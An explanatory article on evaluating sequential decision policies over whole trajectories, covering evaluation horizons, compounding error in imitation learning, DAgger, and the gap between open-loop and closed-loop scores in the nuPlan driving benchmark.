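# Evaluating sequential decision policies over whole trajectories and choosing the evaluation horizon

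## Policies, trajectories and the meanings of "horizon"

In sequential decision-making, each choice changes the situation in which the next one is made. Examples include a doctor adjusting a dose every week, a driver in traffic, a robot packing boxes, and a language model that spends an afternoon writing and testing code. A policy is the rule that picks the actions, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it from data. Before anyone relies on a policy, somebody has to find out how well it performs, which is harder than checking its decisions one at a time.

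An image classifier can be graded one picture at a time because its answers don't affect which picture comes next, but a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. It is therefore natural to evaluate a policy on its trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions that results when it runs from some starting point. This raises three questions: why evaluation must rest on whole trajectories when single decisions are so much easier to check, how long a trajectory should run before scoring stops, and how evaluating one fixed policy differs from searching for the best action in every state, a task that uses much of the same mathematics.

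### The collision-avoidance problem

Aircraft collision avoidance is a good running example because a few numbers describe it completely. The version here is a simplified form of the real engineering problem, taken from the textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022). An intruder approaches an aircraft head on at a constant horizontal closing speed. Once a second, a system on board the aircraft picks one of three actions: no advisory, an instruction to climb at 5 m/s, or an instruction to descend at 5 m/s.

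The state consists of the aircraft's altitude h relative to the intruder, its vertical rate ḣ, the previous advisory, and the time t_col until the potential collision. Each second, h changes by ḣ, and an advisory moves ḣ towards the commanded rate by at most 1 m/s. The aircraft also undergoes a random acceleration of −2, 0 or +2 m/s², with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Real encounters are similarly uncertain, since nobody knows exactly how promptly a pilot will respond or what the other aircraft will do.

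In this problem, a collision means that the intruder is within 50 m when t_col reaches zero. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) instead describes a near mid-air collision as a horizontal separation under 500 feet together with a vertical separation under 100 feet, and requires that this never happen during the flight. The textbook version can check a single instant because the two aircraft pass each other only once.

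A collision carries a penalty of 1, and any change of advisory carries a penalty of 0.01, which discourages the system from switching back and forth. The state includes the previous advisory because, without it, the state and action would not be enough to determine whether the second penalty applies.

Together these pieces form a Markov decision process, a model that Richard Bellman and others studied in the 1950s. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition model T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ (explained below). Costs are negative rewards. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

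In general, a policy π can use the entire history of states and actions. In a Markov decision process, the current state is enough to act optimally, so the policy can be written as π(s), the action it takes in state s. A policy of this form is deterministic, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, π(a | s). The best action can also depend on how much time remains. Kochenderfer and colleagues give the example of a basketball player, for whom a half-court shot is a poor idea until the last couple of seconds. In the collision problem, the state already includes time, so a policy based only on the state can still account for it.

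The book's chapter on testing, *Policy Validation*, compares two policies for this problem. One is the optimal policy, found by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones. The other is a rule of thumb that applies when the aircraft is less than 50 m above or below the intruder and fewer than 30 seconds remain. It advises a climb if the aircraft is above the intruder and a descent otherwise. The optimal policy is much safer and issues advisories about as often.

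### One second of delay

Suppose the aircraft starts 100 m below the intruder, climbing at 5 m/s, with 20 seconds to go, and suppose for the moment that the random acceleration is always zero. If the aircraft just carries on, it gains 100 m in 20 seconds and meets the intruder exactly. A descent advisory can prevent this if it comes early enough and stays in force. The arithmetic of the textbook's model gives these outcomes:

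| Descent advisory begins with | Relative altitude at that moment | Relative altitude at t_col = 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 s left | −55 m | −55 m | miss |
| 10 s left | −50 m | −45 m | collision |
| 9 s left (rule of thumb) | −45 m | −36 m | collision |
| never | none | 0 m | collision |

The decision with 11 seconds left determines whether the aircraft collides with the intruder. Scoring it by its immediate cost would favor waiting, because an advisory costs 0.01, its absence costs nothing, and no collision can happen for another 11 seconds. Even a second later, the two histories are nearly indistinguishable. The aircraft is 50 m below the intruder in both, and it is climbing at 4 m/s in one and 5 m/s in the other. But that difference persists for ten seconds, and the resulting 10 m separates a miss at 55 m from a collision at 45 m.

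With 10 seconds left, no sequence of advisories can save the aircraft, because it cannot change its vertical rate fast enough. A policy that starts the descent at that point makes the best available choice every second until the collision, so a reviewer who looked only at those last ten decisions would find no fault with any of them.

The rule of thumb does slightly worse still. At 10 seconds the separation is exactly 50 m, not less than 50 m, so the advisory comes one second later. More importantly, the rule ignores the vertical rate, which *Policy Validation* gives as part of the reason for the rule's higher risk. The rule treats an aircraft flying level 55 m below an intruder the same as one that is 55 m below and climbing, although the two situations are very different.

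### From one trajectory to an expected score

With the random acceleration restored, a descent that begins in time, with 11 seconds left, can still end in a collision. One time in four, the first second brings an upward acceleration of 2 m/s². If nothing else goes wrong, the aircraft then ends up 20 m higher than planned, and the 55 m miss becomes a collision at 35 m. A downward acceleration can likewise rescue a descent that began too late. A single rollout, meaning one run of the policy, therefore can't show which policy is better, and the comparison requires the probabilities of the trajectories.

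Those begin with the initial-state distribution b, which gives the probability of each state in which a run can start. In one of the chapter's experiments every encounter starts 40 seconds before the potential collision with no advisory in force, and relative altitude and vertical rate vary at random. The intended ranges are presumably 200 m above or below the intruder and 10 m/s up or down. (The printed text has them the other way round, which would put aircraft within 10 m of the intruder's altitude and climbing at up to 200 m/s.)

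Write a trajectory as τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …). Its probability is the probability of the starting state times the probability of every transition after it:

P(τ) = b(s₁) ∏ₜ T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

This form, the one the textbook prints, takes for granted that the policy is deterministic. Each aₜ is then just π(sₜ), and any trajectory with a different action in it has probability zero. When the policy itself picks at random, the probabilities of its actions have to go in as well:

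P(τ) = b(s₁) ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

The number of possible trajectories grows quickly with their length. With three possible accelerations each second, the worked starting state leads to about 3.5 billion different trajectories over 20 seconds under one deterministic policy. The trajectory on which the random acceleration is zero throughout has a probability of one half to the twentieth power, or about one in a million. Corso and colleagues count this growth among the reasons why safety validation is difficult, because failures are trajectories over time and the space to search for them is therefore combinatorially large.

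To get from trajectories to a verdict, the evaluator chooses a trajectory metric f_traj, a function that gives each whole trajectory a number. The evaluation target is then the average of that number over everything that might happen:

f(π) = E[f_traj(τ)]

If f_traj is 1 for a trajectory that ends in a collision and 0 for any other, f(π) is the probability of collision. This probability depends on the transition model and b as well as the policy. For example, if an evaluator chose b so that encounters started with only a few seconds left, even the optimal policy would have many collisions, because the aircraft could not get out of the way in time.

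It often helps to know the expected score from each state separately. That is the value function, U^π(s), the expected score from state s onward when policy π makes every decision. When the metric is a sum of step-by-step amounts, one can build the value function up one step at a time. The score over a single step is U₁(s) = R(s, π(s)), and for longer runs

Uₖ₊₁(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) Uₖ(s′)

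where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. In words: take the reward for this step, then add the average value of wherever the step leads. To return to a single figure for the policy, average the values over the starting states, f(π) = Σ b(s) U^π(s). All of this is evaluation, with π held fixed. Optimisation is the search for a policy whose value is as high as possible in every state.

The subscript k is the number of steps scored, and changing it can greatly change the value. If a collision has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0, the value is the probability of a collision. For the rule of thumb, starting from the state in the worked example and without the random acceleration, that probability is 1. If scoring stops after ten steps, it is 0 for every policy, because the aircraft have not yet met.

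The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t − 1. Discounting is mainly used in problems with no natural end. Without it, a policy that earns 1 per step and one that earns 100 would both have infinite totals, which wouldn't show which policy is better. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, both totals are finite. An encounter between two aircraft ends by itself, so the textbook sets γ to 1. At γ = 0.9, a collision 20 seconds away would count only about 12 per cent as much as an immediate one, and the score would no longer be a collision probability.

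### Four things called a horizon

The evaluation horizon, written H, is the number of steps or the length of time over which an evaluator runs and scores a policy. In the experiment that starts 40 seconds before the potential collision, H must be at least 40 seconds, or no collision can appear in the results.

The planning horizon is how far ahead a policy, or the optimiser behind it, looks when it chooses an action. Some policies plan as they run. *Online Planning*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes receding-horizon planning, in which the system plans to a fixed depth d, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the resulting state. The chapter tries three depths on the collision problem. At d = 10, advisories come only within the last 10 seconds, which compromises safety. At d = 20 the results improve, though some situations still call for an earlier alert, and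 planning deeper than 40 brings no further improvement.

In the worked trajectory, a planner with depth 10 fails because the descent has to begin with 11 seconds left, when the collision is still beyond the 10 seconds the planner looks ahead. Once the collision is within that range, no advisory is enough to avoid it. A planner's depth does not determine how long its evaluation should be. A planner that looks 10 seconds ahead still needs an evaluation that runs to the end of the encounter, because the consequences of its short lookahead appear only there. In other problems a shallow planner does well, because replanning at every step makes up for the short lookahead.

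A prediction horizon is the stretch of future that a forecast or an output plan covers. It can differ from the planning horizon, which is how far ahead a system compares its options. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) tested their planner, PDM-Closed, in nuPlan, a driving simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. The test scenarios last 15 seconds, which is the evaluation horizon. PDM-Closed forecasts the motion of other road users over a prediction horizon of 8 seconds, but to save computation it generates and compares its 15 candidate paths over a planning horizon of only 4 seconds. It then extends the winning path to the full 8 seconds. The simulator's steering and speed controller uses only the first 2 seconds of any plan.

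The fourth usage comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at around 110 minutes. That figure is now dated, and METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models.

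METR's time horizon is a different kind of quantity from H. An evaluator sets H before the test begins, whereas METR calculates a time horizon afterwards from an agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred software tasks. The time horizon is measured in human working time, so a task that takes a person two hours counts as a two-hour task whether the agent needs ten minutes or a whole day.

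## How small errors at single decisions add up

In the collision example, the decision with 11 seconds left settled the outcome, and the ten decisions after it hardly mattered. To judge policies in general, an evaluator needs to know how much each decision adds to the final score, and whether a count of wrong decisions can be used in place of that score.

Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, in which a policy learns from the recorded behaviour of an expert, such as a human driver or a slow but reliable planning program. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains a model to predict the expert's action from the state. The obvious test is to hold back some recordings from training and count how often the model picks the expert's action. This is open-loop evaluation, because the model's predictions don't affect which states it is given next. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy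 runs and its actions determine the states it encounters.

### The performance difference lemma

Let π be the tested policy, π⋆ the expert, and J(π) the expected total cost of running π for H steps. The gap J(π) − J(π⋆) is exactly the sum of one contribution per decision. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) derives this sum by handing over control from one policy to the other, one step at a time.

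Consider a run in which the tested policy makes the first t decisions and the expert makes the rest, and let Jₜ be its expected cost. Then J₀ is the cost of the expert alone and J_H is the cost of the tested policy alone. The gap is a sum of small changes, since everything in between cancels:

J(π) − J(π⋆) = (J₁ − J₀) + (J₂ − J₁) + … + (J_H − J_{H−1})

Take one of these changes, Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁. In both runs the tested policy makes the first t − 1 decisions, so both arrive at step t with the same distribution of states, dₜ. In both runs the expert makes every decision after step t. The only difference is who decides at step t itself. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected cost from step t to the end if the run takes action a in state s and the expert makes all later decisions. With Eₜ for the average over dₜ,

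Jₜ − Jₜ₋₁ = Eₜ[Qₜ(s, π(s)) − Qₜ(s, π⋆(s))]

The bracket is the one-step loss: the extra cost of letting the tested policy make this one decision before the expert resumes. Adding up the steps gives the performance difference lemma:

J(π) − J(π⋆) = Σₜ Eₜ[Qₜ(s, π(s)) − Qₜ(s, π⋆(s))]

This is an exact equality, and it holds for any two policies, good or bad.

The collision example provides a quick check, with the random acceleration switched off, the optimal policy as the expert, and the rule of thumb tested from the starting state 100 m below the intruder. The expert's total cost is 0.01, for one timely descent advisory. The rule of thumb's total cost is 1.01, for a collision and an advisory that comes too late to prevent it. The decision with 11 seconds left contributes 0.99 of the 1.00 difference, because waiting then raises the best achievable future cost from 0.01 to 1. The useless advisory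 with 9 seconds left contributes the remaining 0.01. The other 18 decisions each have a one-step loss of zero.

The lemma averages over dₜ, the states that the tested policy reaches, whereas a test on recordings averages over the states that the expert reached. The two averages are the same at the first step but can diverge after any mistake.

The lemma also has a mirrored version, in which the expert starts each run and the tested policy finishes it. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) rely on it in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. This version does average over the expert's states, but Q is now defined with the tested policy making all the later decisions. How much harm a mistake does then depends on how that policy handles what follows, and recordings of an expert who didn't make the mistake don't show what happens after it. A test on these recordings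 therefore lacks the right states for the first version and the right consequences for the second.

### The same accuracy, very different losses

Suppose a policy picks the wrong action in 1 per cent of the expert's states, independently at each step. Each step off course adds 1 to the loss, including the step where the mistake happens. The expert never leaves the course. This policy scores 99 per cent on the expert's recordings.

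If the policy never recovers from a mistake, it is still on course after t steps only if all t decisions were right, which has probability 0.99ᵗ. Its expected loss over 100 steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99ᵗ from t = 1 to t = 100, or about 37.2. If instead the policy undoes every mistake at the next step, each mistake adds exactly 1 to the loss, and the expected loss is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0.

| Length of the task | Expected loss, never recovers | Expected loss, recovers at once |
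|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 steps | 37.2 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 steps | 901 | 10 |

The middle column shows compounding error. The total loss grows faster than the number of steps because early mistakes lead to states where further losses are more likely. At first, it grows roughly with the square of the task's length. In very long tasks the growth becomes linear, since nearly every run is off course for most of its length and can't lose more than 1 per step.

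"Never recovers" could mean that recovery is impossible, or that the expert could recover but the tested policy can't. The total loss is 37.2 in both cases, but the lemma divides it differently among the decisions. If recovery is impossible, the whole loss is assigned to the first mistake in each run, and the off-course decisions have a one-step loss of zero, like the decisions in the last ten seconds before the collision. If the expert could recover immediately, the first mistakes account for only 0.6 of the 37.2. The other 36.6 comes from off-course states, which are absent from the recordings and in which the tested policy keeps making mistakes that the expert would not make.

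To improve, the policy has to make fewer initial mistakes in the first case, while in the second it could learn to recover from them.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ignoring this problem leads to a bound on the loss that grows with the square of the task's length. If ε is the error rate on the expert's states and each step costs between 0 and 1, then

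J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + H²ε

The mirrored lemma gives a short proof. Over H steps, the policy makes an expected Hε mistakes on the expert's states, and each mistake raises the cost of the remaining steps by at most H, which gives a bound of H²ε. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is 100, the most a run can lose, so it allows both 37.2 and 1.0.

The bound is tight, at least in the worst case. Ross and Bagnell constructed an imitation problem in which the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εH)J(π⋆) + H²ε. One way to get this formula is to put all the errors in the first step. An error rate of ε, averaged over H steps, allows a mistake at step one with probability εH, and each such mistake can incur a cost of 1 at every one of the H steps. With the numbers above, the policy always gets the first decision wrong and gets the other 99 right whenever it sees the expert's states, so it is 99 per cent accurate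 on those states but incurs a cost of 100 on every run.

Ross and colleagues give a second example, due to Matti Kääriäinen, from sequence prediction. A model learns to predict the next symbol from the correct previous one, but at test time it has to use its own previous prediction. Its expected number of mistakes over H symbols is

H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 28.7 for ε = 0.01 and H = 100. The formula fits a sequence of two-valued symbols in which one mistake turns all later predictions wrong until a second mistake happens to turn them right again. Even this accidental form of recovery leaves the loss nearly 29 times as large as the single-decision error rate would suggest.

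### DAgger and recoverability

If the expert's recordings don't cover the states the learned policy reaches, one remedy is to collect data on those states. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) does this in rounds. The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the learned policy runs, the expert labels every state the policy reached with the action the expert would have taken, and the learner trains again on all the data so far. In the early rounds, the expert can also make some of the decisions, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with states that a better one would never visit.

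How much this helps depends on a second quantity. Let u be the largest one-step loss that any action can have in the states the policy reaches. Low values mean that the expert could cheaply repair any mistake, and for this reason later work calls the property recoverability. The lemma then leads directly to

J(π) ≤ J(π⋆) + uHε

where ε is now the error rate on the policy's own states. Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with a guarantee of this form, up to an additive constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH. (In their theorem ε is the average loss of the best available policy on the states collected over all the rounds, and they assume a well-behaved training loss.)

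In the example where the expert could return to the course at once, u is 1. The never-recovering policy errs on 37.2 per cent of the states it visits, and 1 × 100 × 0.372 again gives 37.2. Further training on those states can lower the figure. Where recovery is impossible, u is as large as 100, and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic one. Labels from the last ten seconds before the aircraft collision would not help a learner either.

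In the paper's experiments with the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track that floats in space. Training on more of these laps did not reduce its falls. The laps were much alike and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. DAgger added one lap of data, roughly 1,000 examples, per round. After 5 rounds the kart almost never fell, and after 15 it never did. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the policies from successive rounds at random, still produced about two falls per lap after 20 rounds.

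In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller's training data had no examples of Mario standing right against one, and the controller often got stuck there. DAgger collected the expert's labels for those states when its own controller reached them, and that controller learned to get free. The best DAgger controller covered an average distance of about 3,030 on stages roughly 4,250 long.

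The effect was much smaller in a third experiment, on handwriting recognition. A program read words one letter at a time and used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Plain supervised training got 83.6 per cent of letters right, and DAgger got 85.5 per cent. Ross and colleagues point out that earlier predictions influence only a small part of the input in this task. Most of the evidence about a letter is its own image, which a previous misreading can't change.

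DAgger is not always practical. It needs an expert who stays available, and it has to run an unfinished policy, which is harmless in a video game but can be dangerous in an aircraft.

### When a longer task need not be harder

In 2024 Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra argued that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than the quadratic bound suggests. Their argument concerns log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gave to the expert's action. When it is summed over a recording, it measures how well the policy fits the expert's whole sequence of actions.

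A simple case brings out the main idea. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite class Π of deterministic policies, that the expert's policy is in the class (the usual word is "realisable"), and that the learner has n recorded trajectories. A deterministic policy that disagrees with even one recorded action gives that action probability zero and has infinite log loss, so the learner keeps only policies that match every recording from start to finish. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a share δ of trajectories survives n recordings with probability at most (1 − δ)ⁿ. Summing that risk over the class shows that, with 95 per cent confidence, every surviving policy departs in at most

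ln(20|Π|)/n

of trajectories. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, this is about 1.7 per cent. Until it departs, the policy behaves exactly as the expert would. Afterwards it can lose at most R, the largest total payoff available in a run. Its expected shortfall is therefore at most 0.017R, and H doesn't appear in the bound.

This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. The newer argument instead fixes the number of recordings. Longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as the task grows. A policy that departs in 1.7 per cent of 100-step trajectories makes its first mistake at a rate of about 0.017 per cent per step. By this standard, the policy with 99 per cent accuracy in the worked example is a poor imitation, because it departs in 63 per cent of trajectories.

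This result depends heavily on its conditions. If the policy learns a separate rule for each step instead of sharing parameters across steps, the policy class is a product of H smaller classes, ln|Π| is about H times as large, and the shortfall can grow with the horizon again. If every step can give a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the shortfall can grow linearly even with shared parameters. If both are true, the shortfall can again grow quadratically. In small finite problems with a separate rule for every step, the worst-case shortfall does grow quadratically, even if the learner can query the expert during training.

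An expert who acts at random is also harder to copy. Suppose the expert tosses a fair coin at the first step of an H-step task, and that heads leads to a reward of 1 per step and tails to no reward. An imitator who estimates the coin's bias from n recordings will typically be wrong by about 1/(2√n). If the imitator overestimates the chance of tails by that much, its expected total reward falls short of the expert's by about H/(2√n). Keeping that shortfall to 1 takes about 2,500 recordings for a task of 100 steps and 250,000 for one of 1,000 steps. The number of recordings needed grows with the square of the horizon, even though no error in this example leads to another.

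Foster, Block and Misra also tested the claim in simulation, on Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, and on the Atari game BeamRider. They trained imitators with log loss on tasks of different lengths, rescaling the rewards so that the total did not grow with the task's length, and measured how far the imitators fell short of the expert. As the horizon grew, the shortfall stayed the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider. These results support the claim when the total reward is bounded, as the claim assumes, but they leave open what happens when each extra step increases the total reward at stake.

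*Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, which considers language models that learn from example answers, treats realisability as a strong assumption. The guarantee is meaningful only if the class is small and the demonstrator belongs to it, so the modeller must know a lot about how the demonstrator behaves.

### Continuous actions

A steering angle or the force in a robot's joint can take any value in a range, and an imitator will almost never reproduce the expert's value exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues show that, for a simple class of smooth functions, a learner with n noiseless examples can get within about 1/n of the right answer and still have an exact-match error rate of 100 per cent. An argument based on counting trajectories without any departure doesn't help here, because every trajectory contains one at the first step. The effect on the whole trajectory depends instead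 on whether the small departures shrink or grow.

Small errors can compound even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The paper proves this, and its main construction is a system in which the effect of a disturbance fades exponentially both when nobody acts and when the expert is in control. The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and sees only recordings. If the imitator is a smooth policy without memory, its loss when it runs for H steps can still exceed its error on the expert's states by a factor that grows like 1.05 to the power H, up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Before it reaches that ceiling, the factor is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200.

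The proof uses two systems that look identical in the expert's recordings. With the construction's free parameter set to 0.4, each has a state with two coordinates, x and y, and two controls, v and w:

- System 1: next x = 1.4x + 0.6y + v, next y = −0.6x + 0.2y + w
- System 2: next x = −0.9x + 0.6y + v, next y = 0.2y + w

Without control, both systems settle to zero. System 1 does so only because x and y counteract each other, since x alone would grow by 40 per cent per step.

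In both systems, the expert's choice of v includes the term −0.6y, which cancels the effect of y on x. The recordings in this region all start at x = 0 and stay there, so they show how the expert responds to y but not to x. Its response to x is −1.4x in system 1 and +0.9x in system 2.

An imitator that copies the visible part has to choose a response ax for the invisible part. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in system 1 and by a − 0.9 in system 2. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the size of x grow by 15 per cent per step in both systems. Any other choice makes it grow faster in one of them. An initial error of 0.0001 reaches about 0.1 after 50 steps. The full construction produces that initial error by starting some runs in another region, where the imitator has to learn a curved function and can't get it exactly right.

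Doing nothing would have been safe in either system, but it would not have copied the expert. The instability comes from combining the system with an imperfect copy of its controller.

In simulations of this construction, the policy's loss on held-out expert data fell throughout training, but its performance when run declined. Choosing a saved version by held-out loss would therefore have favored the later, worse policies. Random actions outperformed every learned policy because they left the system's own stability intact.

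These are worst-case results for a system built to be difficult. They show that stability and a smooth expert don't guarantee good behaviour, but they don't show how often such failures occur on real robots. Walker2d also has continuous actions, and the horizon did no harm there.

The paper also identifies ways to avoid this problem, one of which depends on the data. If the expert's control is stable and the recordings spread widely enough around the usual path, for instance because the expert's actions include some random noise, then the loss of plain behaviour cloning grows only linearly with H for a given training error. In the two-system example, such recordings would include states where x is not zero and would show the right response.

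Richer policies can also help. A policy with memory can use the result of its first action to identify which system it is in and then respond correctly. In a one-dimensional version of the problem, a policy that alternates between the two candidate responses will use the right one within two steps. Common methods in robotics have some of these features. Action chunking commits to several actions before checking the state again, and diffusion policies generate actions by gradually refining random noise, so their randomness can vary with the state. Both did better than plain cloning in the simulations, and chunking avoided the exponential growth. Simchowitz and colleagues call their evidence for these benefits preliminary. They also prove that when the system is unstable without control, there are high-dimensional problems in which no policy learned from the recordings alone can avoid exponential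 growth.

### When single-decision accuracy is informative

When actions are discrete and the expert is deterministic, an evaluator can use recordings to limit a policy's expected shortfall by counting the held-out trajectories that the policy matches from start to finish. If it matches 98 per cent of them, its expected shortfall is at most 2 per cent of the largest possible total reward, however long the task. The share of matching decisions supports a similar conclusion only if the evaluator also knows that one mistake does little to reduce the total reward when the tested policy continues after it, as in the handwriting task, where a mistake does not change the next image.

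With continuous actions, the corresponding condition is that the tested policy and the system are stable together. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the loss is then at most a constant, independent of H, times the total error on the expert's states. Stability of the expert alone is not enough, as the two-system example shows.

One can test directly whether a policy recovers from its mistakes by starting some runs slightly off the expert's path and seeing whether the policy returns to it. Held-out accuracy can't show this. In the two-system example, starting with a small nonzero x would reveal the problem within a few dozen steps, even though the policy would still match every recording of the expert almost perfectly.

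## When step-by-step accuracy and actual driving disagree

Automated driving shows how far open-loop and closed-loop results can diverge, because researchers have run both tests on the same planners. A driving planner takes in the road layout, the other road users and the car's own motion, and returns a path for the next few seconds. The open-loop test measures how far this path is from a human driver's recorded path. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and the other traffic either replays its recorded motion whatever the car does, or uses a simple driving model to react to it.

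*nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a benchmark with all three versions of the test and used merging to show a flaw in distance measures. A driver can often merge safely either at once or a moment later, but a distance measure penalises whichever option the human didn't take. Distance can therefore misjudge even a single plan, before any error compounds.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives another reason, unrelated to distance, that open-loop and closed-loop tests can disagree. Closed-loop scores also depend on the simulator's physics, chance, and the controller that turns a path into steering and braking, and these may not appear in a recording. A disagreement therefore does not necessarily mean that the open-loop test is wrong.

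### The nuPlan experiment

In 2023, Dauner and colleagues ran both tests on 1,118 of nuPlan's 15-second scenarios. The open-loop test scored 8-second forecasts of the car's own path. All scores range from 0 to 100.

The open-loop score combines errors in position and heading, and it falls to zero for a scenario if the forecast strays too far from the human's path. The closed-loop score is a weighted average multiplied by penalties. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) gives weights of 5 for keeping a long enough time to collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for obeying the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that makes 80 per cent of the expected progress and is otherwise faultless scores 94. If it leaves the road, it scores 0 for that scenario, however well it drove otherwise.

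One of the tested planners, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), is a rule more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of a lane and sets the car's acceleration from its speed and its distance to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Open is a small neural network that receives the lane's centreline and the car's motion over the past two seconds, but no information about other vehicles. PDM-Closed, described earlier, uses variants of IDM to generate its 15 candidate paths. Urban Driver, GC-PGP and PlanCNN are learned planners from earlier research.

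| Planner | Closed loop, reactive traffic | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Open | 54 | 50 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human's path | 80 | 94 | 100 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner but one of the worst closed-loop scores. Excluding PDM-Hybrid, the rank correlation between the open-loop and reactive scores is about −0.77, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Six planners are too few to establish a general negative relationship, but choosing among these six by open-loop score would have meant choosing a planner that drives poorly.

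In one scenario from the paper, IDM gets a low open-loop score because it takes a different lane from the human driver, but a high closed-loop score because it stays on the road. PDM-Open picks the human's lane and forecasts well. Once it is driving, however, small errors in its first moves become part of the motion history it receives next, and it extrapolates them until the car leaves the road. This can't happen in the open-loop test, where the history always comes from the human driver.

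Dauner and colleagues also varied the network's inputs, and the results fit this explanation. In a version without the centreline, adding the motion history raised the open-loop score from 69 to 72 but cut the reactive closed-loop score from 51 to 38. Of the three earlier learned planners, PlanCNN, which receives no information about the car's own motion, scored highest in closed-loop driving and lowest in open-loop forecasting.

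### How PDM-Hybrid scored well on both tests

PDM-Hybrid drives exactly as PDM-Closed does, with a closed-loop score of 92, but its open-loop score of 84 is 42 points higher. The open-loop score covers all 8 seconds of a plan, while the simulator's controller receives only the first 2. PDM-Hybrid keeps PDM-Closed's path for those 2 seconds and adjusts the later points with a neural network much like PDM-Open. The extra 42 points therefore come entirely from the part of the plan that the controller never receives.

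When Dauner and colleagues let the network adjust the path from the start, the open-loop score rose to 87 and the reactive closed-loop score fell to 58. When they delayed the adjustments until 3 seconds into the plan, the driving stayed the same and the open-loop score dropped to 72.

An early version of PDM-Hybrid won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which ranked 25 teams by the average of the three scores. In the table, PDM-Hybrid averages 90 and PDM-Closed averages 76, although they drive identically. The next two teams in the challenge averaged 87 and 85, so the unused seconds of the plan probably determined which team won. Dauner and colleagues suggest limiting any such forecasting test to the short horizon that affects driving, about 2 seconds.

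### The effect of simulated traffic

The closed-loop scores also have problems. Replaying the human's path scored 94 with replayed traffic but only 80 with reactive traffic. The path is the same in both tests, so the drop must come from the other vehicles, which no longer move as they did when the human chose that path. PDM-Closed beats the human recording by 12 points with reactive traffic, but this is weak evidence that it drives better than the human did.

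The reactive vehicles also run the same kind of model as the tested IDM planner, and Karnchanachari and colleagues warn that this may give IDM an unfair advantage. This advantage can't account for much of IDM's lead in the table, because IDM scores 76 with replayed traffic, where no other vehicle uses the model. PDM-Closed has a different advantage, because it ranks its candidates with a scoring function that closely resembles the benchmark's own and simulates them with the benchmark's vehicle settings.

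Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Replayed vehicles can hit the planner's car when it isn't where the human driver was, while reactive vehicles stick to the centre of their lanes and are far too passive. The planners also receive the exact positions of everything around them, which real sensors can't provide.

The size of the gap also depends on training. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained their own version of Urban Driver with methods meant to help it cope with unfamiliar states. On the same 0 to 100 scale, it scored 90 in open loop and 67 with reactive traffic. It beat a simpler learned planner on both tests, so a planner can evidently drive better without forecasting worse. IDM still drove better than Urban Driver, scoring 76 with reactive traffic.

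### NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation

A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, does not score distance from the human's path. The planner produces one 4-second path from real camera images, and the benchmark simulates a car following it. The resulting score, PDMS, depends on what happens to the car:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

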